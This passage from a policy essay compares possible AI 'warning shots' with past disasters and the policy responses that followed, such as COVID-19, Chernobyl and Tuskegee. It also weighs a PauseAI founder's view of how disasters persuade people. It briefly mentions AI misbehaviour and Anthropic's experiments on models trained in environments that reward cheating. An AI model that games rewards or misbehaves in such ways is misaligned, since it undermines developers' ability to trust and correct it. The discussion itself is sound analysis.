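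The pandemic shows that a trigger is weak without a required response. After WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, most Western governments did little for another six weeks. The International Health Regulations set criteria for declaring an emergency but largely left the response to each government. A company's own commitments have a further weakness because the company can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

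### Whether disasters persuade people who are unprepared

The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, explains failed warnings differently. She argues that a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it would mean, and that others may be shocked for a while but will not know what to conclude.

She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She already knew the arguments among linguists and computer scientists about whether a machine could ever hold a conversation, and she knew that nobody had programmed the rules of grammar into this one. When she saw it talk, she decided that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime, and within months she left her job in another field and started the campaign. She writes that she reacted this way mostly because of the thinking she had already done. She concludes that campaigners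 should teach people about AI risk instead of hoping for a disaster, a hope she also finds callous.

Her view fits the reforms that followed earlier epidemics. In Taiwan and South Korea, officials who had been through SARS or MERS knew what a cluster of unexplained pneumonia might mean. Her view also fits the spread of vaccine refusal, since an existing movement had its own account of the pandemic ready.

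During the lockdowns, hundreds of millions of people who had never thought about epidemics changed their behaviour within weeks, because the news from Italian hospitals was enough to frighten them. Being taught about a danger beforehand seems to matter less for how people first react than for what they do once the fright is over.

Her own example is also less clear than it seems. She says ChatGPT affected almost everyone because almost everyone believed computers could not talk like that, but campaigners had not taught them this belief. If we treat every disaster that fails to persuade people as proof that they were unprepared, nothing can show the theory to be wrong. A fair test would measure what people believed before an incident and then see whose views changed.

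*Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason why an incident might influence people who know little about AI. Governments are bad at acting on predictions about technology, but after an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that has already occurred. A pause or compulsory oversight could become possible without officials accepting a whole theory of AI risk.

Readers of the campaigner's essay raised two more objections. One reader argued that public attention comes in bursts, so campaigners should prepare for brief opportunities as well as persuading people slowly. She agreed that progress can be uneven, but said nobody can use a sudden opportunity without having laid the groundwork. Another thought that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study a real failure in detail, as investigators do after a plane crash.

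*Will there be warning shots?* doubts that AI companies can learn in this way yet. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. Anthropic's later experiments on models trained in environments that reward cheating are a step towards diagnosing the causes of misbehaviour, but developers still understand their models far less well than NASA understood its rockets.

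### Choosing among reference cases

Other events would lead to quite different forecasts.

| Reference case | What followed | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study, exposed in 1972 | A 1974 law that led to ethics boards for federally funded research on people | Binding review where the government provides the money |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months | Fast agreement on reporting accidents, if a trusted international body already exists |
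| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | A law phasing in double hulls for tankers | A narrow repair of the fault that caused the accident |
| Cloning of Dolly, 1997 | Growing opposition to genetically modified crops in Europe | Public hostility without much harm |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Japan shut all its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany decided to close its own | Strong national reactions, some of them temporary |

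In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades without telling them they had it. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally it led only to a voluntary action plan. Severity alone clearly does not decide the outcome.

With so many cases available, people can easily pick the one that suits them. In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman compares AI with the attacks of September 2001 and with COVID-19, both of which he thinks involved a failure of imagination. But he chose them from the biggest disasters he had covered, which excluded dangers that people failed to imagine but that never arrived, and dangers that people imagined and prevented. COVID-19 is also an odd example of that failure, because British and American officials had rehearsed a respiratory pandemic in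 detail, though Friedman acknowledges that experts had prepared in theory.

Kidd (2022), in *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, asked whether it is appropriate to predict governments' responses to AI from their responses to COVID-19, as a warning about weaponized pandemics, or to Hiroshima, as a warning about nuclear winter. Both cases can be used, because they are relevant to different parts of the problem. COVID-19 is useful for predicting how a frightened public behaves and how long its attention lasts. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better guides to whether governments will restrain a profitable industry. Nuclear weapons are more informative than any of these about rivalry between the United States and China.

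Kidd also asked what any change in pandemic risk since COVID-19 would suggest about funding after a warning shot from AI. The American record suggests large sums for the emergency and small permanent increases for prevention. AI safety might do somewhat better, because companies and private donors can pay for it without waiting for Congress.

His last question was whether events like Hiroshima lead by default to programmes of deterrence and give small actors great destructive power. Hiroshima did lead to deterrence, but 80 years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because enriching uranium or producing plutonium requires industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Training the most advanced AI is similarly expensive. But anyone who steals a finished model can copy it and run it for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, so a dangerous AI could probably spread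 further than nuclear weapons have.
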